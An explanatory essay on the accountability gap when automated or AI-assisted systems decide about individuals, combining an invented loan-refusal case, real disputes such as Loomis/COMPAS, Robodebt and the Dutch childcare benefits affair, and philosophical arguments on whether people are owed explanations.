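# Explainability and the accountability gap for AI decisions affecting individuals

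## What is the accountability gap in AI decisions about people?

The accountability gap exists when a decision harms someone and nobody is able or required to give reasons for it, answer for it and put it right. It has become a practical concern because software now contributes to so many decisions about individuals. EFF's *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), an overview from a US digital rights organisation, lists landlords, employers, courts, government agencies, insurers and police among those who use AI systems in ways that may affect people's rights.

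In an invented case, Teresa Blum, a courier with a permanent contract, applies on her bank's website for a €6,000 loan to replace her van. Within a minute the bank declines, saying that it considered the information she supplied and information from other sources. Blum does not know what those sources are, whether a person looked at her file, whether it contains a default that belongs to someone with a similar name, or how far she fell short. When she telephones, the employee can see the word "declined" and a risk score. The bank bought the scoring software from a company Blum has never heard of. The law in many countries would require the bank to tell her more, but how much more varies widely.

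Blum is the decision-subject, the person whom the decision concerns. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system to decide, and the company that built the software is the vendor. The refusal is an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person that software produces wholly or largely, so a human may also take part. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, observed that public bodies mostly use algorithms to inform a human decision-maker and seldom let them issue the final decision alone. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, point out that most so-called decision tools only produce recommendations, but add that this does not make the resulting decisions less consequential.

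### Accountability as a relationship

People use the word "accountability" for almost any quality they would like an institution to have. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it more narrowly as a relationship in which an actor must explain and defend its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The forum can question the actor's account and pass judgment on it, and the actor may face consequences.

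This definition rules out several things that often pass for accountability. An organisation that publishes documents about its software is transparent, but it is not accountable unless a particular forum scrutinises them. Consulting the public beforehand does not count either, because accountability in this sense comes after the fact. Scholars had disagreed about whether the definition should include possible sanctions, and some thought that reporting and debate were enough. Bovens included sanctions because he thought an actor who risks nothing is merely supplying information. The consequences need only be possible and can be as informal as bad publicity.

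Bovens was writing about European public institutions, and the definition does not fit Blum's case perfectly. The bank is plainly an actor, but Blum is a weak forum because she can neither compel a reply nor impose a penalty. Researchers who have applied the definition to software handle this problem in different ways. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), someone harmed by blameworthy action almost always belongs to the forum and may demand an explanation. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) keeps regulators as the forum and adds the public as a third party, which often has to press its claims through the courts. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) starts from the people who complain and describes them as seeking accountability, which those in charge may grant, bargain over, deflect or refuse. That last description seems closest to Blum's position, since she can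 ask for an explanation but only somebody with more power can make the bank give one.

### Reasons, someone who answers, and a remedy

The gap has three parts. The decision-subject may get no reasons, may find nobody who has to answer, or may have no way of getting the decision put right. These roughly follow the three phases that Busuioc draws from Bovens: information, explanation and consequences. Remedy needs separate attention, however, because the actor can face consequences without the decision-subject being helped, as when a regulator fines the bank but Blum still has no van.

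An organisation can close one part of the gap and leave the others open. Suppose the bank now tells Blum that it refused her because of two recent defaults. She has a reason, but the call centre cannot discuss it. The bank refers her to the vendor, which replies that it only supplies a score and that the bank decides what to do with it.

The reasons given for a decision can also explain very little. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examined 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had filed in a public EU database after restricting content or accounts. In 18, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule the platform cited; on a stricter reading, the number was 24. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked, but the findings illustrate how a platform can complete a form for reasons without telling the reader much.

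Suppose instead that a named manager at the bank accepts responsibility for the refusal and agrees to meet Blum, but has only the same risk score as the call centre. Busuioc argues that public officials cannot outsource their duty to give reasons, and that they stay responsible for decisions in which they defer to software. But holding someone responsible does not enable them to explain the decision. An explanation does not guarantee a remedy either. Bovens notes that ombudsmen can scrutinise an agency and recommend improvements but usually cannot enforce them.

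Finally, the bank's complaints team might grant the loan as a gesture of goodwill. Blum would get her van, but nobody would have found out why the bank refused her. If the cause was another person's default, that default would still be in her file when she next applied to rent a flat.

### Why the basis of a decision stays hidden

A decision is opaque when people cannot find out what it was based on. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article "How the Machine 'Thinks'" distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical expertise among the people affected, and the complexity of the models. The distinction matters because addressing one source does little to address the others.

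Busuioc points out that a vendor may withhold even a very simple model as a trade secret, such as a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions. The remedies for this secrecy are legal and commercial. Legislators can require disclosure, deployers can insist on access when they buy, and auditors can inspect the software in confidence.

If a court ordered the vendor to give Blum its code, she would still lack the expertise to understand it. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, observes that an explanation that satisfies an expert may be impenetrable to a layperson, so whether it is adequate depends on who receives it and what they want it for. Deployers' own staff are often in the same position. Busuioc doubts, for example, that judges who receive a defendant's risk score can assess the data and assumptions that produced it. More disclosure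 will not help such people, who need plain-language explanations, training, or an independent expert to read the material for them.

Even after that, the model's complexity remains. Blum might hire a statistician, give them the code, the model and her complete file, and learn only that thousands of quantities combined to produce her score. Somebody then has to replace the model with a simpler one or produce a post-hoc explanation, which is an account computed afterward for a model that people cannot read directly. A simpler model is sometimes just as accurate. Busuioc cites research in which models with two or three input features predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use and that draws on 137 features. That finding covers one prediction task, so it doesn't show that every complex model has a simple equivalent.

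### Why full access may not be enough

The people who build a learned credit model cannot explain what it does because they do not write a rule that covers Blum. They choose a structure and a training procedure and supply records of past borrowers. The procedure then repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical weights until its outputs are close enough to what those borrowers did. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

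A developer with full access can read every weight and run Blum's application again to reproduce her score, but may not find any identifiable step at which two defaults become a refusal. A deep neural network mixes her income with other inputs in many intermediate quantities, and Busuioc notes that these need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Lazar describes learned models in which relationships can jump suddenly or change direction, so a little more income might lower the estimated risk for one applicant and raise it for another. No single weight then records how much income matters, because that depends on the rest of the file.

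Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the internal mechanisms of such networks. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, they could extract features from language models with billions of parameters, though it is still an open question whether such methods can give a complete understanding. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several different parts of one network could each reproduce the network's behaviour, a single part could have several interpretations, and several distinct algorithms fitted the same network. Two competent engineers could therefore examine the same model and give Blum different accounts, each supported by good evidence. The paper raises the possibility of a pragmatic standard, under which an explanation need only help people to predict or control the model. That might satisfy an engineer, but it is less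 obviously enough for someone who wants to know why she was refused.

### What an explanation is an explanation of

People who ask for an explanation may want different things. Blum wants to know why she was refused, which calls for what researchers call a local explanation. A regulator may want to know how the system treats applicants in general, which calls for a global one. Tajouri and colleagues give an example of a local explanation for a credit refusal. The applicant starts from a baseline risk of 0.4. Low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job subtracts 0.1, which gives 0.8, above the lender's cut-off. This is an example of feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a model's output. Averaging the size of these contributions over many applicants gives a global ranking of the inputs. The ranking can mislead when someone applies it to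 an individual. Defaults may matter most across all applicants, while an applicant with no defaults is refused because of income alone.

The other common form of local explanation is the counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) give the example of telling an applicant that the lender would have approved the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher.

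Neither form covers everything that went into the refusal. The bank chose the cut-off, and the reason for that choice isn't in the model's workings. Busuioc argues that when an employee reviews the score, a full account has to cover both the model's output and what the employee did with it.

An explanation describes how or why a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons why it was right or lawful. Lazar similarly distinguishes causal explanations of an act from normative ones. Either can exist without the other. A bank might truthfully explain that it refused Blum because of her postcode, yet have no acceptable reason for using postcodes. It might also defend the refusal by citing a sensible policy on household debt that played no part in the calculation. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) allows for this second case, stating that a justification gives reasons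 why a decision is good but does not necessarily describe the process that led to it.

Both distinctions apply at once, as Blum's case shows.

| | Blum's refusal | The bank's scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation** | Two defaults and a low income took her score over the cut-off. | Across all applicants, defaults move the score most. |
| **Justification** | The bank's lending policy excludes anyone with two recent defaults, and she has two. | Tests show that the model predicts repayment reliably and treats groups of applicants fairly. |

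Huang and Grote use "justification" only for the system as a whole. Experts must provide it by showing that the model is reliable and its use defensible. However, a good track record does not show that the model is right in an individual case, since a model that is right about nineteen applicants in twenty may still be wrong about Blum.

As Brandes recounts, US courts judge a government agency on the reasons it gave when it acted, and treat reasons it adds later as suspect. The EU's Court of Justice treats inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance, so an agency can reach the right result and still fail in its duty to explain it.

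The explanation Blum needs depends on whether the bank was right about her. If the defaults are hers, she may want recourse, the steps that would get her a better decision next time. If they are someone else's, advice to raise her income doesn't address the error, and she needs contestability, the ability to challenge the decision as wrong and have the bank correct it.

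## What has happened to people who could not get reasons?

Teresa Blum is invented, but real people have been in her position. A mobile-phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check, Uber drivers lost their accounts, and rejected job applicants sued Workday, whose software screens applications. The most detailed records come mostly from disputes with public bodies, where judges and official inquiries have questioned officials and read their documents.

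### Eric Loomis and the COMPAS score

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached. COMPAS, then sold by Northpointe, uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to compare the defendant with a larger group. It produces three scores from one to ten, for risk before trial, risk of reoffending and risk of violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three.

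The judge told Loomis that the COMPAS risk assessment had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to a total of eleven years, six of them in confinement. Yet the background report had warned that the scores were not intended to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

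Eric Loomis knew his scores but not how Northpointe had calculated them, because the company treated its method as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Bradley (2016) pointed out for the state's supreme court that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the assessment, including one that recorded twelve previous arrests. That would have let him catch a wrong entry, but neither he nor the sentencing judge could find out how much the twelve arrests counted. A defence expert testified that the judge did not even know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

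Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing and lost. Bradley held that judges may consider COMPAS scores as long as the scores do not determine the outcome, and the sentencing judge had said the sentence would have been the same without them. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

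The ruling required any Wisconsin background report containing a COMPAS score to warn judges that the vendor kept its method secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggested it might overstate the risk posed by minority offenders, and that such tools need constant monitoring. These warnings may make a judge more cautious, but they give a defendant no new way to check the score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

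### The Houston teachers

A federal court in Texas took a stricter view of a vendor's secrecy the following year. Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a "value-added" formula licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the growth in the test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average. It divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and used the resulting score to sort teachers into five bands, the lowest of which was for scores below −2.

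The Houston Independent School District wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas wrote in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) that the union's president had identified twelve members who lost their permanent contracts over low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or moved to other posts before any formal hearing. Letters to some teachers cited a "significant lack of student progress" or insufficient growth "as reflected by value-added scores".

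Those letters gave a reason no teacher could test. SAS withheld its equations and code even from the district, which admitted it neither verified the scores nor paid anyone else to do so. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access than a teacher would get. Finding a mistake would not have helped much either, because the district told teachers that correcting one score meant rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would be "very costly" and might change all the other scores. Since the scores depended on one another, a teacher would also need everyone else's data to verify her own.

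The court concluded that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores and allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. It rejected their other claims, including that EVAAS was an irrational way to measure teaching, because the constitution lets governments use blunt tools. SAS could keep its method secret, but the district could not then use that method to dismiss teachers. The case never reached trial, so nobody established whether any particular teacher's score was wrong.

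The district had already dropped SAS in 2016. In October 2017 it settled and agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers who cannot independently test or challenge those scores, according to the union announcement reproduced in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017). The teachers' national union, the AFT, reported that the district would also pay $237,000 in legal costs and set up a panel of staff and managers to advise on appraisals. The suit sought an end to the practice but not damages, so it offered little to teachers who had already left.

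### The Arkansas home-care recipients

Somebody at SAS presumably understood the formula used in Houston, but senior officials at the Arkansas state agency could not explain the algorithm their agency applied.

ARChoices is an Arkansas programme within Medicaid, the US public health insurance scheme for people with low incomes. It pays for aides who help older and disabled people live at home. Until January 2016, a nurse decided how many hours of help each person needed. After that, the nurse asked more than 280 questions, and an algorithm called RUGs sorted the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. The state said the old system had invited favouritism and the new one was more objective. Almost half of the recipients lost hours, according to Chief Judge Smith's 2022 appeal ruling in *Elder v. Gillespie*. Legal Aid of Arkansas, in *ARChoices*, put the number at about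 4,000.

One of them was Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, had advanced dementia and used a feeding tube. Her assessment cut her weekly care from 46 hours to 35. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours to 32, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. The agency's notices did not adequately explain the cuts. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented both, says the programme's director and senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody at the agency who could explain it. The agency also admitted losing the data it had used to decide how many hours each group should get.

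At the trial in October 2016, Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who invented the algorithm, found that the state's software had placed Jacobs in a less severe category than it should have (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts*, 2016). The news organisation The Markup (2020) described another error that came out only through litigation. The vendor's software had not properly accounted for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people.

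Jacobs won on notice. The judge ruled that the agency had to keep her at her old hours unless it explained the change in writing, in plain terms and with reference to her health. Justia's docket for *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* shows that he rejected her claim that the programme lacked ascertainable standards. Jacobs had died by the time he awarded legal costs in July 2017, and the order named her estate.

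The agency rewrote its notices but kept the algorithm. Ledgerwood and other recipients then sued in state court, alleging that the new system had cut their hours by an average of 43%. In May 2018, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, a judge barred the agency from using RUGs to allocate hours because it had not properly notified the public of the change when it adopted the rule. A week later, the judge held the agency in contempt for violating that order, as Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*.

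A replacement system introduced in 2019 found 30% of people on the programme ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the recipients' lawyers. Three people sued after losing their services for two to three months during their appeals, which federal rules forbid. The agency admitted this and called it a mistake. In 2023 it settled for $460,000, including $120,000 for each of the three, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

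Fries thought the state had introduced his algorithm badly, but he did not accept that ordinary people had to be able to understand it. "My washing machine isn't simple," he told a reporter, in an article excerpted in the University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the owner of a washing machine can see when the clothes come out dirty, while Jacobs's son could see that the state wanted to take away eleven hours but not that its software had put his mother in the wrong group.

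### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents childcare benefits in advance and checks their entitlement later. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for risk, and employees manually reviewed those with high scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that these employees were given no information about why the model had selected an application. The model's inputs included whether the applicant held Dutch nationality, and in July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

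The model was only one part of the affair. Fraud teams also investigated whole childminding agencies and treated their customers as suspects. The tax authority interpreted the law to mean that parents had to repay the entire benefit if they had failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill, or could not document paying it. For some families that came to tens of thousands of euros. If officials decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, the parent could not get a normal repayment plan.

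Parents often didn't know what they had supposedly done wrong. In 2017 the National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 families connected with one childminding agency. The tax authority had stopped their benefits and demanded documents without making clear what was missing. Some parents who later requested their files received pages that officials had mostly blacked out. Going to court seldom helped, because the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

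A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and senior officials in public. Its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), criticised the tax authority, the cabinet, parliament itself and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month. The government promised €30,000 to each wronged parent, with more for those who had lost more. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. The state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims, many of whom waited years for full compensation.

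### Robodebt and the simple rule

The calculation in Australia's Robodebt scheme required only division, so complexity cannot explain what happened there. Between 2015 and 2019, the government scheme compared the income welfare recipients had reported with their tax records. If someone did not supply details of past earnings, the software divided the annual figure by the 26 fortnights in a year and assumed the person had earned that amount each fortnight.

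A student might earn A$13,000 in six months of work and then claim benefits for six months with no income. Averaged over the year, that is A$500 a fortnight. The student truthfully reports earning nothing while on benefits, but the software treats each of those reports as A$500 too low and calculates a debt.

The letters asked recipients to confirm their income and did not clearly explain the averaging or its consequences. People then had to find years-old payslips to disprove a debt that the government had never properly established. The government claimed about A$2,750 from Deanna Amato and took her tax refund. When officials recalculated the debt from her actual earnings, it came to A$1.48. She sued, and in November 2019 the government conceded that averaged income alone could not establish her debt.

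When Australia's Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the debt scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A clear explanation would have helped people see the mistake sooner, but it could not have justified the debts, because they had no lawful basis.

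### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The newest of these disputes is still open, so most of this account is allegation. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth insured him through Medicare Advantage, a privately run form of the US public insurance for older people. According to a complaint filed in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023, the insurer stopped paying for his therapy in a nursing home after 19 days and said he could safely go home. His family paid for his care until he died in 2023.

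Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth say that it relied on nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long patients will need care by comparing them with earlier patients. They also say that staff refused to show patients and doctors the predictions, calling them proprietary. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin) reported that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need.

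In September 2026, social media posts presented the UnitedHealth lawsuit as breaking news about an AI with a 90% error rate, which prompted Potter (2026) to write *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. The figure comes from the plaintiffs' claim that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were overturned. It doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong, because very few patients appeal and those who do may well have stronger cases.

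The judge dismissed some of the claims in February 2025 but let others proceed, including one for breach of contract. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Becker's Payer Issues reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that the order covers all documents that analyse or discuss nH Predict, records of the company's internal AI review board, and the names of the medical directors and care coordinators involved in denials for 300 patients.

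In May 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for exchanging evidence and for asking to proceed as a class action. During the summer the two sides argued over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, and the company filed an amended answer on 4 September. At the end of September, nearly three years after the complaint, the case had not reached trial and no court had decided whether nH Predict caused any wrongful denial. Five of the eight plaintiffs named in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) are the estates of people who have died.

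### Sorting the cases

Secrecy is the most common of Burrell's three sources of opacity in these cases. Companies or officials kept information secret in Wisconsin, Houston and the Netherlands, and the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth did the same. Arkansas mainly lacked expertise, although its algorithm was also intricate. The Dutch model is the clearest candidate for opacity through complexity, but officials could have told parents which document was missing without understanding a learned model. Robodebt fits none of the three neatly, because the government could have described its rule in one sentence but did not do so.

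| Case | Main source of opacity | Reasons | Someone to answer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loomis** | Trade secrecy | Scores and inputs, but no weights | The judge answered for the sentence, nobody for the score | None for Loomis; warnings in later reports |
| **Houston** | Trade secrecy, even towards the deployer | A score that teachers could not check | The district, which could not verify the score | Limits on future dismissals |
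| **Arkansas** | Lack of expertise, then complexity | Notices that did not explain the cuts | Officials who could not explain the algorithm | Old hours for Jacobs; later a ban on the algorithm |
| **Dutch benefits** | Official secrecy, with some complexity | Often no clear accusation | Nobody effectively until the parliamentary inquiry | Compensation, often years late |
| **Robodebt** | Failure to disclose a simple rule | A debt without a clear account of the averaging | The government, after court cases and an inquiry | Refunds and compensation |
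| **nH Predict** (alleged) | Trade secrecy | Predictions withheld from patients | UnitedHealth, which denies that the tool decides | Undecided |

Most remedies came from litigation or a public inquiry, and most came late. Ledgerwood was an exception, at least for a time, because he won his administrative appeal in June 2016, within months of his assessment. But that decision left the algorithm in place for everyone else, and recipients were back in court by the following January.

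## Are people morally owed an explanation?

Judges in Wisconsin, Texas and Arkansas had to decide what the law required, while philosophers have asked whether a bank or a welfare agency owes people an explanation even where no law requires one. If it does, a legal system that lets Teresa Blum's bank give no explanation denies her something she is owed. Otherwise, legislators may still require explanations, but they are free to give them up for lower costs or greater accuracy.

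### Self-advocacy in institutions people cannot leave

Much of the debate responds to Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022), which defends such a right. She starts from the premise that a right limits what decision-makers may do. Anyone who proposes one must therefore show that it protects a weighty and widespread interest against a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that the burden it imposes is tolerable. A burden is tolerable if nobody affected, including the decision-maker, could reasonably reject the arrangement.

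Vredenburgh calls this interest informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to put their interests to those who make the rules, plan their conduct to meet the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. These abilities depend on one another. For example, Blum would be unwise to save for a year before reapplying if she had no confidence that the bank would correct an error in her file.

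This interest matters most in institutions that are both hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchy, some people have authority over others, and knowledge of the rules and the facts is scattered across many offices. Those in charge can abuse their power or fail to understand the people under it. An institution is non-voluntary if people cannot avoid its power, as with the police, or if it distributes goods they can hardly do without. Some private firms are non-voluntary in this second sense, including banks, since Blum could avoid a particular bank but probably could not do without credit.

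Vredenburgh argues that such institutions are legitimate and fair only if people can advocate for themselves. A state may not punish people who had no chance to obey its rules, and a competition is unfair if some competitors cannot find out how they are judged. She illustrates the threat to self-advocacy with Josef K., whom the authorities in Kafka's novel *The Trial* arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. She intends the right to an explanation to cover opaque bureaucracies as well as opaque algorithms.

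### The kind of explanation this supports

Most people probably need more than a sign that a decision went wrong in order to challenge it. Vredenburgh considers the case of Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer used a personality test and rejected him. Nobody explained the rejections, but a friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and the friend's information seems to have been enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Most applicants who heard that they had scored "red" would not know what the test was supposed to measure or whether that had anything to do with the job.

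People who want a say in the rules, or who want to challenge how someone applied them, need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. Vredenburgh calls this a rule-based normative explanation, and it is closer to a justification than to an account of what the software did. People who want to plan need a rule-based causal explanation, which combines the rule with what generally brings about the outcome the institution cares about. For example, the bank might tell Blum that it lends to people who are likely to repay, and that people whose debts are small compared with their income usually do. Neither kind of explanation reconstructs how the model reached her score.

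A simple explanation may leave out what matters, while a detailed one may be useless to anyone who cannot afford an expert. Tailoring explanations to each person would require organisations to collect more data and document every step. Vredenburgh therefore asks only for a high-level description of the rules, together with free experts who help people use it, much as caseworkers do in welfare offices. The organisation can keep a complex model for making decisions and use simpler, approximate rules to explain them. She points out that once public campaigns had revealed the averaging method behind Robodebt, Australian welfare recipients were able to dispute the claims against them without an account of each debt.

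The proposal suits Robodebt unusually well because one faulty rule produced the debts. Blum's problem may be a default that belongs to someone else. Telling her that recent defaults usually lead to refusal won't alert her to the mistake unless the bank also tells her that it thinks she has two. Vredenburgh's view allows for this, since an explanation meant for accountability should show that the decision-maker applied the rule properly. But the explanation then has to cover Blum's own file, which reduces the proposal's savings.

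The duty also varies with the stakes. Vredenburgh would rule out an opaque process that imposes serious harms or withholds things people are entitled to if they have no opportunity to learn how to comply. She accepts more abstract explanations for processes that distribute benefits. For hiring, she leaves the extent of the duty open and points to US discrimination law, under which employers have to justify a practice once statistics show a troubling pattern.

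She also warns that an explanation cannot overturn a decision if there is no appeals process. Where there are few routes to a good job, she adds, it may be better to create more routes than to coach everyone in the rules.

### Power that the public can inspect

Vredenburgh argues that the decision-subject has a right to an explanation, while Lazar argues for a duty to explain to the political community as a whole and regards the two arguments as complementary. He defines power as the ability of some people to shape the prospects, options and attitudes of others who cannot do the same to them. Software can concentrate this power. Influencing bail decisions across many US jurisdictions once required going through legislatures and courts, but the head of Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, could do it by telling engineers to adopt one definition of fairness instead of another.

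In Lazar's view, good results are rarely enough to make such power acceptable. The powerful must also keep within limits, follow publicly known rules and face challenge when they break them. They must also have the right to exercise power, which he bases on authorisation by the people subject to it, usually through democratic processes. Lazar imagines a state that uses its power for justified ends, but whose citizens have no possible way of finding out whether it does so legitimately or with proper authority. He thinks it almost true by definition that such a state fails both standards. Reasonably competent members of the community must therefore be able to check whether the standards are met, and they can do so only if the powerful can explain their decisions and the software behind them.

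On this view, a private letter to Blum would not be enough, even if it answered all her questions, because other citizens still could not judge how the bank uses its power. Pamuk describes a case in *Beyond Transparency* that shows the difference more starkly. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups and revoke the visas of those it identified. The press reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. Officials showed the students no evidence and did not explain how they were using the tool. They therefore failed the students by Vredenburgh's standard, and also the American public by Lazar's.

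Lazar makes an exception for choices that are rightly a person's alone to make, such as those about some gifts and close relationships. It is less clear how his argument applies to a single bank among many competitors. Its customers never voted to authorise it, although a legislature that licenses banks may have authorised it on their behalf.

Pamuk doubts that explanations addressed to individuals always protect them from power. Suppose a child-protection agency tells parents what would lower their risk score, such as giving up alcohol or moving to a new home. They have little choice but to comply, even if they cannot see why these changes matter or why the agency chose them over others. The explanation gives them a way to keep their child, but it also gives the state control over how they live. Pamuk concludes that governments should give the public a justification of the whole system,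 measured against standards set through politics. This objection is aimed at counterfactual explanations like the agency's, and it has less force against Vredenburgh's proposal, which includes the reasons for the rules.

### Consent and trust

Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start with a company's request for consent. Blum presumably ticked a box that allowed the bank to process her data. Her consent counts only if she was competent, acted voluntarily and was reasonably well informed, so even ordinary consent requires an explanation beforehand. With machine learning, however, that explanation is bound to be incomplete, because the company often cannot predict which data the model will use or what it will infer from them.

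Kim and Routledge conclude that consent has to work partly as an assurance, much like a promise. The company invites people to trust it with matters it cannot yet describe. Accepting that invitation is reasonable only if there is evidence that the company will answer for what happens. Kim and Routledge count its readiness to explain itself afterward as such evidence.

Kim and Routledge derive two rights to an explanation. People whom an automated decision has harmed or wronged can demand a remedial explanation, because otherwise they may not know what needs correcting or who should correct it, and because a genuine apology includes an account of what happened. Everyone whose data a company uses, harmed or not, can demand an updating explanation so that they can decide whether to keep trusting the company. Kim and Routledge compare this with surgery, where a patient who agrees to have tissue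 removed should still be able to refuse if the hospital later wants to use it for research.

One of Kim and Routledge's main examples is the Apple Card, which Apple and Goldman Sachs launched in August 2019. David Hansson received a credit limit twenty times his wife Jamie Hansson's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs said it did not base decisions on factors like gender. Kim and Routledge think Jamie Hansson should also have received a local explanation, which would cover her own result.

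They show how this would differ from a global explanation with a simple scoring rule:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Each x is one of the applicant's characteristics, measured relative to the average, and each β is the weight the model gives to it. A global explanation lists the largest weights, while a local one lists the largest products of weight and characteristic. If income has a weight of 0.5 and length of credit history a weight of 0.3, income matters more overall. But for an applicant with a nearly average income (0.1) and a very short credit history (−2), income adds 0.05 to her score and credit history subtracts 0.6. The global explanation would list income first, even though her credit history affected her score far more. In models that do more than add up their weighted inputs, it is harder to separate the contribution of each characteristic.

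The trust argument applies to fewer cases than the other two. Kim and Routledge accept that the right loses much of its basis where an organisation can justifiably act without consent, as courts and tax authorities often can. The argument is therefore a poor fit for the cases of Eric Loomis and the Dutch parents.

Whether trust requires explanation is also uncertain. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) argues that people can trust a model nobody can explain, as long as there are good reasons for what it does. Kim and Routledge's argument for a right to explanation relies on the premise that explanation offers an assurance nothing else can, though they later call it a fitting but perhaps not exhaustive sign of a company's commitment. If independent audits gave people equally good grounds for trust, their argument would be much weaker.

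### The case against a right

Some philosophers think that opaque decisions can wrong people for reasons other than the missing explanation. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, which concerns both what they know about a person and how they act on it. A bank manager who has only a risk score might fail to give Blum proper consideration, even if Blum never asked why the bank refused her.

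In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that, in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. They consider the most popular versions of the right: a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right to a higher-level explanation of the whole system, and a right based on public reason, the idea that those in power should rely on principles no citizen could reasonably reject. They argue that each is either superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure what people want from it.

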